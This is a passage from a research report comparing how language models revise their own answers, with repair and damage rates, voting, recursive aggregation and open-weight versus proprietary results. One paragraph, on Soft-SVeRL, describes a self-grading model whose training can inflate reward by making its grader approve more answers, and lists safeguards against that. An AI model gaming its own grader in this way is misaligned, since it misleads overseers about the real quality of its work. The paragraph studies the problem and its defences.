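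A better-controlled experiment on BoolQ held the first answers of 11 models fixed and varied only the instruction. Of the five instructions, two urged the models to keep their answers, two urged them to switch, and a neutral one told them to double-check and change an answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one by the least. With stronger pressure to switch, the number of correct answers made wrong rose more than the number of wrong answers corrected.

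### Revising only some answers

Revision fixes some answers and spoils others, so a system could try to revise only those likely to benefit. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to make this choice from the first answer alone, using signs such as the model's confidence and whether the answer had the required format.

| Model and task | Keep | Always revise | Gate decides |
|---|---|---|---|
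| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, GSM8K | 87.2% | 90.3% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

A gate beats constant revision only if it blocks more revisions that spoil right answers than revisions that fix wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, constant revision lost 8.5 points, while gated revision gained 5.2. The gate let through 276 revisions that fixed a wrong answer and 106 that spoiled a right one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it added only 0.6 points to the gain from constant revision, and for Qwen3-Coder it blocked the whole improvement.

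Zhang also used a selection procedure to choose one of the three policies for each model and task. The chosen policy left accuracy below the starting level in 10 of the 82 cases. Those figures may be too favourable, because Zhang could not confirm for every case that the gate was tuned and tested on separate data. A gate also needs labelled examples from the task, which a user with a new kind of problem won't have.

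### Why the rates do not belong to a model

The 14-point loss at a 90% starting accuracy is only an illustration, because a model that good would make different mistakes and have different rates. Reitich argues more generally that *r* and *d* are specific to the procedure, the set of problems and the information in the prompt.

In one experiment, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems on its own and then again with another model's solutions in view. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% when it saw Mistral's solutions. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but got 114 of the 419 problems it had solved correctly wrong, so even correcting all 81 would not have made up for the loss. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% when it saw Llama's solutions.

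In a second experiment, Reitich kept the model the same and changed only the context. Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests and so needed no revision. Ordinary self-revision broke 28 of them (7.8%). When the prompt also contained material that Mistral had written to help, the model broke 100 (28.0%).

The rates also vary with difficulty. Reitich measured them on arithmetic problems with one to five levels of nested operations and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. A single pair of rates predicted accuracy well when the new set had the same mixture of problems. When the new set contained only one level of nesting, predictions from the single pair were off by 7.1 points on average, compared with 3.8 points for rates measured separately at each level.

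Many papers report only accuracy before and after revision, which limits what readers can learn about how often revision repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. In Huang and colleagues' 2023 test, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after revision. Reitich shows that it could have repaired anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers while spoiling between 8 and 17 right ones. The damage rate is therefore between 4% and 9%, but the repair rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. In the version that used the answer key, the system did not revise right answers, so the rise to 195 means it repaired exactly four wrong ones.

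### Which tasks benefit

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks suited to revision. One was SAT, in which the model had to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Such values can be very hard to find, but a model can check them by substituting them into the formula. The researchers also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test.

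The paper gives each outcome as a share of all answers. Converting those shares into the two rates shows that DeepSeek V3.1, an open-weight model, gained for very different reasons on different tasks.

| Task | Before | *r* | *d* | Break-even accuracy | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | 78.6% | 68% | 0.5% | 99% | 92.7% |
| BBEH, open answers | 35.3% | 22% | 7% | 76% | 47.0% |
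| BBEH, multiple choice | 39.0% | 11% | 8% | 58% | 42.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 22% | 20.0% |

On the formulas, the model corrected two-thirds of its wrong answers and almost never spoiled a right one. On Humanity's Last Exam, it spoiled nearly two-thirds of its right answers, but its accuracy still rose 6.5 points because few of its first answers were right. That gain is weak evidence that the model can check its work, since a model that corrected and spoiled answers at the same rates would lose accuracy on any exam where it started above 22%.

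Stav and colleagues had two strong models score each kind of task in BBEH for how easily an answer could be checked and how much reasoning it required. Gains from revision tended to be larger on tasks with higher scores, with correlations of 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning. On tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending a film, revision improved accuracy only a little or reduced it.

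The study also includes word games, where there may be no single right move. In *Codenames*, a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, as if told to change it, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Other models did not respond this way, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score rose from 1.89 to 2.07.

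All these comparisons use the first answer as the baseline. Revision took one or two extra calls, and the study does not test whether using those calls for a vote or a fresh attempt would have worked better.

### What a vote can and cannot fix

Replacing an answer with a single new attempt does not change average accuracy, because the new attempt is as likely to be right as the old one. New attempts help only when a system combines them or has a way to choose among them.

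In this report's first example, revising raised a hypothetical model's accuracy from 60% to 65%, with a repair rate of 20%, a damage rate of 5% and three calls per problem. The system could instead use those three calls to sample three new answers and take a vote. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right and the system breaks ties at random, the vote is right 65% of the time when all wrong answers agree and 74% of the time when no two do. To reach 74% by revising, the model would have to repair about 44% of its errors at the same damage rate. In practice, voting usually gains less than this, because a model solves some problems almost every time and others almost never.

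Taking a vote over more attempts makes it more likely to return the model's most common answer, which doesn't help if that answer is wrong. Suppose 30% of attempts at a problem are right, 40% give the same wrong answer, and the rest are scattered over many other answers. A vote over 10 attempts returns the right answer about 35% of the time. This falls to 11% with 100 attempts and to nearly zero with 1,000.

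Revision can change which answer is most common. If one round corrects 20% of each kind of wrong draft and spoils 10% of the right ones, the right answer's share rises from 30% to 41%. The most common wrong answer falls from 40% to 35% even if every spoiled draft switches to it, so a vote over many revised answers now picks the right one. This is presumably how Liu and colleagues' loop solved the hexagon problem, where a plain vote had failed.

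But the model may be least able to detect the shared mistake. If revisions never repaired that mistake but fixed 30% of the scattered errors, the right answer would reach only 36%, still behind the mistake's 40%. The vote depends on the repair rate for the most common wrong answer, which an average repair rate can hide.

Revision can also improve a vote even when it spoils more answers than it repairs, because repaired solutions all reach the same answer while spoiled ones can reach different wrong answers. Bilal and colleagues found such a net loss for some models in some rounds, but the final vote still usually beat a vote over unrevised solutions.

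### Comparisons at equal compute

Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give the plain vote an equal budget. They justify using the extra calls for revision by arguing that new samples soon become repetitive. On AIME 2024, they grouped solutions by text similarity and found about 1.2 groups among two solutions and only 2.5 among 32. But solutions with similar text can reach different answers, so this doesn't rule out a gain from a larger vote.

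*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) makes a closer comparison. Its method, RSA, starts with a pool of 16 solutions to a problem. In each call, the model sees the problem and four solutions drawn at random from the pool, and writes an improved one. Sixteen calls produce the next pool, and after ten steps the system returns one solution at random. The researchers compared RSA with majority voting, using the same number of calls (160), and with ten rounds of ordinary revision. They ran all three on the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

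| Method | Calls | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Reasoning games | Graduate-level knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 43.9% | 27.2% | 53.9% | 41.9% |
| Revision of one draft | 10 | 53.3% | 39.2% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Majority vote | 160 | 68.3% | 35.0% | 65.2% | 48.2% |
| RSA | 160 | 73.2% | 47.6% | 69.0% | 47.4% |

Ordinary revision did well for the number of calls it used. It beat a single attempt on every task. On HMMT, ten rounds of revision scored higher than a vote over 160 attempts, but each contest has only 30 problems and the difference was about one problem, so it is safer to call them roughly level. On AIME, revision was 15 points behind the vote. The experiment did not include a vote over ten attempts, which would have been the fair comparison.

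RSA beat the vote on everything except the knowledge questions, which are multiple-choice. Both methods used the same number of calls, but each RSA call after the first step also had to process four earlier solutions, so RSA used more compute. When the model used its calls to write solutions and judge each one separately, it scored only 48.2% on AIME, 20 points below the vote. The model could improve solutions by comparing them, but it was poor at choosing among them when it judged each one separately.

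RSA is ordinary revision when the model sees one solution instead of four and the pool holds only one. Results improved most when the model saw two solutions instead of one, probably because it can tell that at least one is wrong if their answers differ. This also fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that two wrong drafts were about as harmful as one, since their models never had a correct draft to compare.

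In mathematics, the share of problems with at least one right solution in the pool hardly changed from step to step. RSA mainly spread right answers that were already among the first 16 attempts. It can therefore reach the right answer when a vote among those attempts would not, but it seldom solves a problem that all of them get wrong.

*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025), by Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, shows that "equal compute" can mean two things: equal tokens on the path that leads to the final answer, which roughly determines how long a user waits, or equal tokens across all calls, which measures total compute. In their Parallel-Distill-Refine method, the model writes several drafts in parallel, condenses them into a short summary of agreements, contradictions and open questions, and starts again from the summary. For the same waiting time, this method beat a single long chain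 of thought by 11 points on AIME 2024 and 9 on AIME 2025. The parallel drafts used more tokens in total, so these gains do not show that the method would beat a vote among sampled answers with the same total compute.

### The token limit can decide the winner

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares 32 fresh attempts with 16 attempts plus at most one correction of each. A small trained classifier flags attempts that are probably wrong, and another chooses where to cut them. The reasoning model keeps the text before the cut, receives the instruction "Resolve this concisely." as a new user message, and rewrites the rest. Because it relies on trained classifiers, the method is not purely intrinsic self-correction.

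Across four open-weight reasoning models and six sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy was 55.3% with corrections and 37.1% with fresh attempts. This comparison favors corrections, because adding more fresh attempts cannot raise a pool's average accuracy. When the classifier picked one answer from each pool, accuracy was still higher with corrections, at 63.0% compared with 52.0% for fresh attempts. Corrections also helped more than replacing the flagged attempts with fresh ones.

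Much of the advantage came from a limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B got 5.8% of its single attempts at AIME 2024 right under that limit. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, which allowed up to 64,000 tokens per call, about 83% of the same model's first answers were right. The correction included an instruction to be concise and, for this model, skipped the thinking phase, so it probably helped largely by getting the model to finish within the limit.

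When Jeon and colleagues tripled the length limit, fresh attempts did as well as corrections or slightly better for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and the advantage of corrections fell to 7 points for the DeepSeek model. They had not retrained their classifiers for longer attempts, which may have made the corrections less effective. Even so, a model that often reaches the length limit can gain a lot from a correction, and that gain is a poor guide to how revision affects finished answers.

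### Why some models improve over many rounds and others decline

If the two rates stay constant, a model improves each round if it starts below its long-run share of correct answers and declines if it starts above it, as GPT-OSS-20B appears to have done. At its measured rates, Llama-3.1-8B would rise from 17% to 43%, 55% and 60% over three rounds and level off at 65%, with more than half of the gain in the first round. If both rates are only a few percent, as they may have been on Liu and colleagues' hardest problems, improvement can continue for dozens of rounds.

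Jeon and colleagues tested up to three rounds of correction on the two Qwen3 models. The first round produced most of the gain. When the system accepted every correction, Qwen3-4B kept improving through the third round, while Qwen3-8B peaked at the second and then declined slightly. When the system accepted a correction only if the classifier rated it higher, the first round produced better results but later rounds added nothing. This resembles the trade-off between stopping and always revising, because a filter prevents some harmful changes early on but can also block useful ones later.

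Bilal and colleagues' results were less regular. They ran eight solutions through two to five rounds before the vote, on a set of contest problems worth 2.5 points each. After two, three, four and five rounds, Ministral-8B scored 45.0%, 35.0%, 42.5% and 40.0%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 25.0%, 27.5%, 32.5% and 27.5%. Differences of one to four problems can easily be chance, but the scores show no sign that more rounds reliably help. RSA's accuracy, by contrast, rose over ten steps on nearly every task, perhaps because comparing several drafts keeps the damage rate low.

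The rates can also change between rounds. As the easier errors get fixed, *r* will probably fall. The right answers that survive several rounds are probably the ones the model is most confident in, so *d* may fall too. Both changes would make later rounds matter less. But DeepSeek-R1's damage rate on checklist items rose sharply in the second revision, so a forecast based on its first revision would have missed most of the decline in its performance.

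The two-state chain also assumes that an answer's history does not matter, so a right answer that was once wrong is as likely to stay right after the next step as one that was right from the start. Reitich tested this on a sequence of two different steps. After Mistral had solved arithmetic problems and pairs of linear equations, it solved them again with Llama 3.2's solutions in view. In the second step, Qwen 2.5 checked and corrected the results. If history does not matter, the rates for the two steps should combine to give the rates for the whole sequence.

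On average, the combined probabilities were nearly correct, although one was off by 13 percentage points for one group of problems. Predictions for new problems were less reliable. In one sample, predictions from a single set of rates differed from the final accuracy by 12 points on the equations and 11 on the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each kind of problem reduced those errors to 2 and 6 points. The steps involved three different models, so the test only indirectly supports using this method for a chain in which one model revises its own work many times.

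## Is the weakness specific to open-weight models?

Proprietary models also accept flawed proofs, gain little from unaided revision and sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones. Wrong drafts mislead some open-weight models much more than proprietary ones, but public weights are probably not the reason. Liu and colleagues made a claim about open-weight reasoning models in general after testing one, which was also small and trained on a larger model's chains of thought. Their experiment can't show which of these features mattered.

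### Openness, size and training

Publishing a model's weights does not change what the model computes. The Chinese company Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps from 24 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. If both versions were the same, publication did not affect how well the model checked its work. To test the effect of openness directly, researchers would send the same prompts to a downloaded copy and to the developer's service, with the same settings and token limits.

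Openness can still have indirect effects, because developers may train a model differently if anyone will be able to download it. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) before releasing its weights. A proprietary service may also run extra attempts or checks that outsiders cannot see, which would make its model look better at self-correction than it is.

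To isolate the effect of size, researchers need two models from one family with the same training. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a suitable pair, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion. DeepSeek trained both on similar amounts of text and used the same later training stages. With more time to think, Flash matched Pro on reasoning tasks but fell behind on knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks. Giving both models the same wrong drafts would show whether resisting a wrong draft depends on size.

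Comparisons within model families disagree on whether larger models are less affected by wrong drafts. On HMMT 2025, Cheng and colleagues' wrong drafts lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score by 38 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 13, although the two had started within three points of each other. In the Nemotron family, however, the 32B model's score fell by 15 points and the 7B model's by only 9. Some of the drafts shown to the larger Nemotron may have been its own, which could have made the mistakes harder for it to detect. Size has a clearer effect on the use of feedback, as RefineBench's results for the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs show.

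To isolate the effect of training, the two models compared should have the same size and, ideally, the same starting point. Chen and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, rewarding one for its answers and the other for its verdicts. Kong and colleagues' checker allows a similar comparison before and after training, because it kept its 35 billion parameters. After training, it outscored GPT-5.5 at checking proofs, so a fairly small model with public weights can be a good checker.

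There is no equally good evidence for revision. Jeon and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which are the same size but were trained differently. Corrections helped the DeepSeek model more, but it skipped its thinking phase when correcting, so the difference may come from the procedure.

### Why the comparisons between the groups disagree

Proprietary models have a clear advantage in only one of the three main comparisons.

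| Measure | Open-weight model | Proprietary model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost with one wrong draft in view, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-32B: 23.5 points | GPT-5: 5.8 points |
| Balanced F1 at checking proofs, reasons scored | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 65.1 | GPT-5.5-xhigh: 64.9 |
| Change in pass rate after four unaided revisions | DeepSeek-R1: −0.1 points | Gemini 2.5 Pro: +1.8 points |

These results are compatible because they measure different skills in models of different ages. In the wrong-draft test, the choice of problems may also have favoured the proprietary models. Cheng and colleagues kept problems that their three open-weight reference models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Without a draft, Qwen3-32B solved 55% of the selected AIME 2025 problems and GPT-5 solved 88%. A model that can easily solve a problem can probably also dismiss a wrong answer to it easily. A fairer test would give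 each model problems that it solves about half the time without a draft. If GPT-5 still lost less accuracy, that would be better evidence that it resists wrong drafts better.

The developer and release date don't explain the whole difference. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives the same month for GPT-OSS, but GPT-OSS-20B lost 33 points on the same problems. The two models could differ in size and training.

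The tie at checking proofs involves newer models and a narrower task. A checker has to find the flaw but not write a better proof, so two models can check equally well and still differ in how much they copy from a draft when they revise. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, often failed to recover even after rejecting the incorrect draft.

A model that resists wrong drafts also won't necessarily improve its answers through revision. If it ignores every draft, it does no better than it would on a first attempt. In RefineBench, models must also guess what a hidden checklist requires, which makes revision harder for both open-weight and closed models.

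### What developers report about training

DeepSeek now trains its general models to grade responses as well as write them. For tasks that no program can easily grade, *DeepSeek-V4* describes reinforcement learning in which the same model does both, grading against a written standard. The training improves both skills together and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, but it does not directly teach the model to revise a response using criticism.

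Such training can also make a model too lenient when it grades. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that when the same parameters write and grade responses, an update can raise the measured reward just by making the grader approve more of them. The grader may also share the mistaken beliefs behind the responses it grades. As safeguards, the method averages several verdicts on each response, keeps training the grader on labelled examples and penalises approval of items that fail. Whatever safeguards DeepSeek used, DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 29% of the flawed proofs in VerifierBench, slightly more than GPT-5.5-xhigh did.

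DeepSeek-V4's final training stage is a form of distillation, but it differs from the training of Liu and colleagues' 8B model. That model learned from chains of thought that its teacher had written. In "on-policy distillation", the student writes its own attempts and learns to match the teachers' probabilities for each next token. DeepSeek used more than ten specialist teachers and minimised

Σ *w*ᵢ *D*(student ‖ teacher *i*),

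where *w*ᵢ is the weight given to teacher *i*. The distance *D* is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over the possible next tokens, with *p* as the student's probability and *q* as the teacher's.

Suppose the student has just made a mistake and must either carry on, which it does with 90% probability, or go back to check. The teacher's probabilities are the reverse. The distance is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76. It falls to 0.51 if the student becomes equally likely to do either, and to zero if it matches the teacher. The student therefore gets guidance on its own mistakes. Kumar and colleagues had blamed the failure of imitation partly on examples that contained a different model's mistakes, so this method might teach recovery better, but only where the teacher would notice the mistake. DeepSeek used the method to combine the specialists' skills and did not state self-correction as a purpose.

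Another design choice in DeepSeek-V4 could hinder revision. In conversations that use tools, the model keeps all its earlier reasoning in context, even after a new message from the user, so it doesn't have to work out its position again during a long task. But if Cheng and colleagues are right about drafts, failed reasoning left in context could also mislead later attempts.

Some developers have models check their own work mainly to make them better at solving problems. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training phase in which the model judges its own attempts, with an emphasis on hard cases. This phase starts when the model's progress stalls. According to the report, it speeds up learning and improves solutions, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that practice at checking also improves solving.

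Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026), a paper on an earlier model in the same series as GLM-5.2, describes training software that supports tool use, feedback from the environment and several turns of interaction. Such training can teach a model to respond to outside results, which is a separate skill from judging a finished solution without them.

Comparing Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro isolates the effect of later training unusually well, although only on general ability. According to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), Moonshot kept Kimi K3's size of 2.8 trillion parameters and did not repeat the pretraining, but used much more compute for later training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. The model's score on Artificial Analysis's general index rose from about 44 to 55. Both models are open-weight and the same size, so neither openness nor size can explain the rise.

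Some of the improvement seems to involve revision. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) describes especially large gains on tasks that need repeated coding, debugging and revision. In an example from Kimi's launch post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026), the model repeatedly improved a program that makes a simulated human walk. The figure collapsed within seconds at first but eventually walked for 11.2 seconds. When changes to the reward failed to improve the arm movements, the model stopped adjusting the reward and investigated the simulator's physics instead. That is better than repeating a failed approach, but the company chose the example, and the simulator supplied outside feedback at every stage.

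### Thirteen models review their own choices

Recent models from the large US developers can also change right answers to wrong ones when they review a choice. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with thirteen versions of GPT, Grok and Gemini. The study included no DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM or Kimi models, so it cannot compare the open-weight families with the US models.

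In each problem, a model chooses the fastest of four designs for a system that runs language models. Its evidence comes from a simulator to which the researchers have added one flaw. For example, the simulator might give each pair of processors its own connection when the pairs actually share one. Problems come in twos, with the same designs, flaw and simulator recommendation. The recommendation is right in one problem despite the flaw, and wrong in the other because of it. A model that always follows the simulator gets exactly half of the problems right.

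After choosing, each model had to review its choice and name any flaw it thought mattered. It received no new information but could open files it had skipped. Each model faced 58 problems three times, making 174 choices. The table shows repair and damage rates calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Right at first | Corrected | Made wrong | *r* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 14 | 1 | 67% | 1% |
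| GPT-6.1 Sol | 137 | 14 | 1 | 38% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95 | 21 | 2 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99 | 8 | 3 | 11% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 31 | 10 | 36% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89 | 17 | 15 | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87 | 16 | 1 | 18% | 1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87 | 2 | 0 | 2% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 102 | 10 | 3 | 14% | 3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 102 | 23 | 9 | 32% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 1% |
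| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 86 | 3 | 0 | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94 | 20 | 4 | 25% | 4% |

In total, the models corrected 179 choices on review and changed 50 from right to wrong, and twelve of the thirteen models improved. The rates of both kinds of change vary widely even among GPT models, so a model's developer is a poor predictor of how well it revises.

A correction in this test doesn't always reflect better judgement. All 17 of GPT-5.6 Terra's corrections came on problems where the simulator's recommendation was wrong, and all 15 of its new errors came where the recommendation was right. The review mostly made the model more likely to reject the simulator's recommendation. All 14 of GPT-6 Astra's corrections went the other way, accepting sound recommendations it had first rejected. About a quarter of the responses that identified the flaw still chose the wrong design.

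Some of the gain came from reading more. GPT-5.6 Sol had looked at the altered code in 4% of conversations before its first choice, and in 80% by the end of the review. Hwang and colleagues did not give the models an independent second attempt with the same extra computation, so the results don't show whether review works better than starting again. They also cover only one round of review.

### How far behind open-weight models are

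Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the general gap between open-weight and proprietary models as the number of days since a public proprietary model first reached the open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading one from the United States, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. K3.1 Pro's gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights.

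The gap depends on the skill and the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer gap in computer security. The earlier *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Open-weight models may therefore look closer to the frontier on well-known public tests such as AIME than they would on unfamiliar problems.

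Running Cheng and colleagues' test on K3.1 Pro would help show whether a general lag in ability explains the earlier results. K3.1 Pro now matches Claude Fable 5.1, a proprietary model about a year newer than GPT-5. If resistance to wrong drafts improves with general ability, K3.1 Pro should lose no more accuracy than GPT-5 did. If it loses as much as Qwen3-32B did, the lag can't be the explanation, and K3.1 Pro's training would be the next thing to examine.

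The main studies of repeated revision (Liu et al., Cheng et al., Lee et al., Bilal et al. and Jeon et al.) don't include the models needed for this comparison. Their multi-round tests used older or much smaller open-weight models, and none covered DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.5, Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo. VerifierBench does cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, but only as checkers of finished proofs. Among recent large open-weight models, Nemotron 3 Ultra has revised proofs over several rounds, in Moshkov et al.'s IMO system. Its score came from a search that began with 384 attempts per problem, so that score doesn't show how often a single revision repaired or spoiled a proof.
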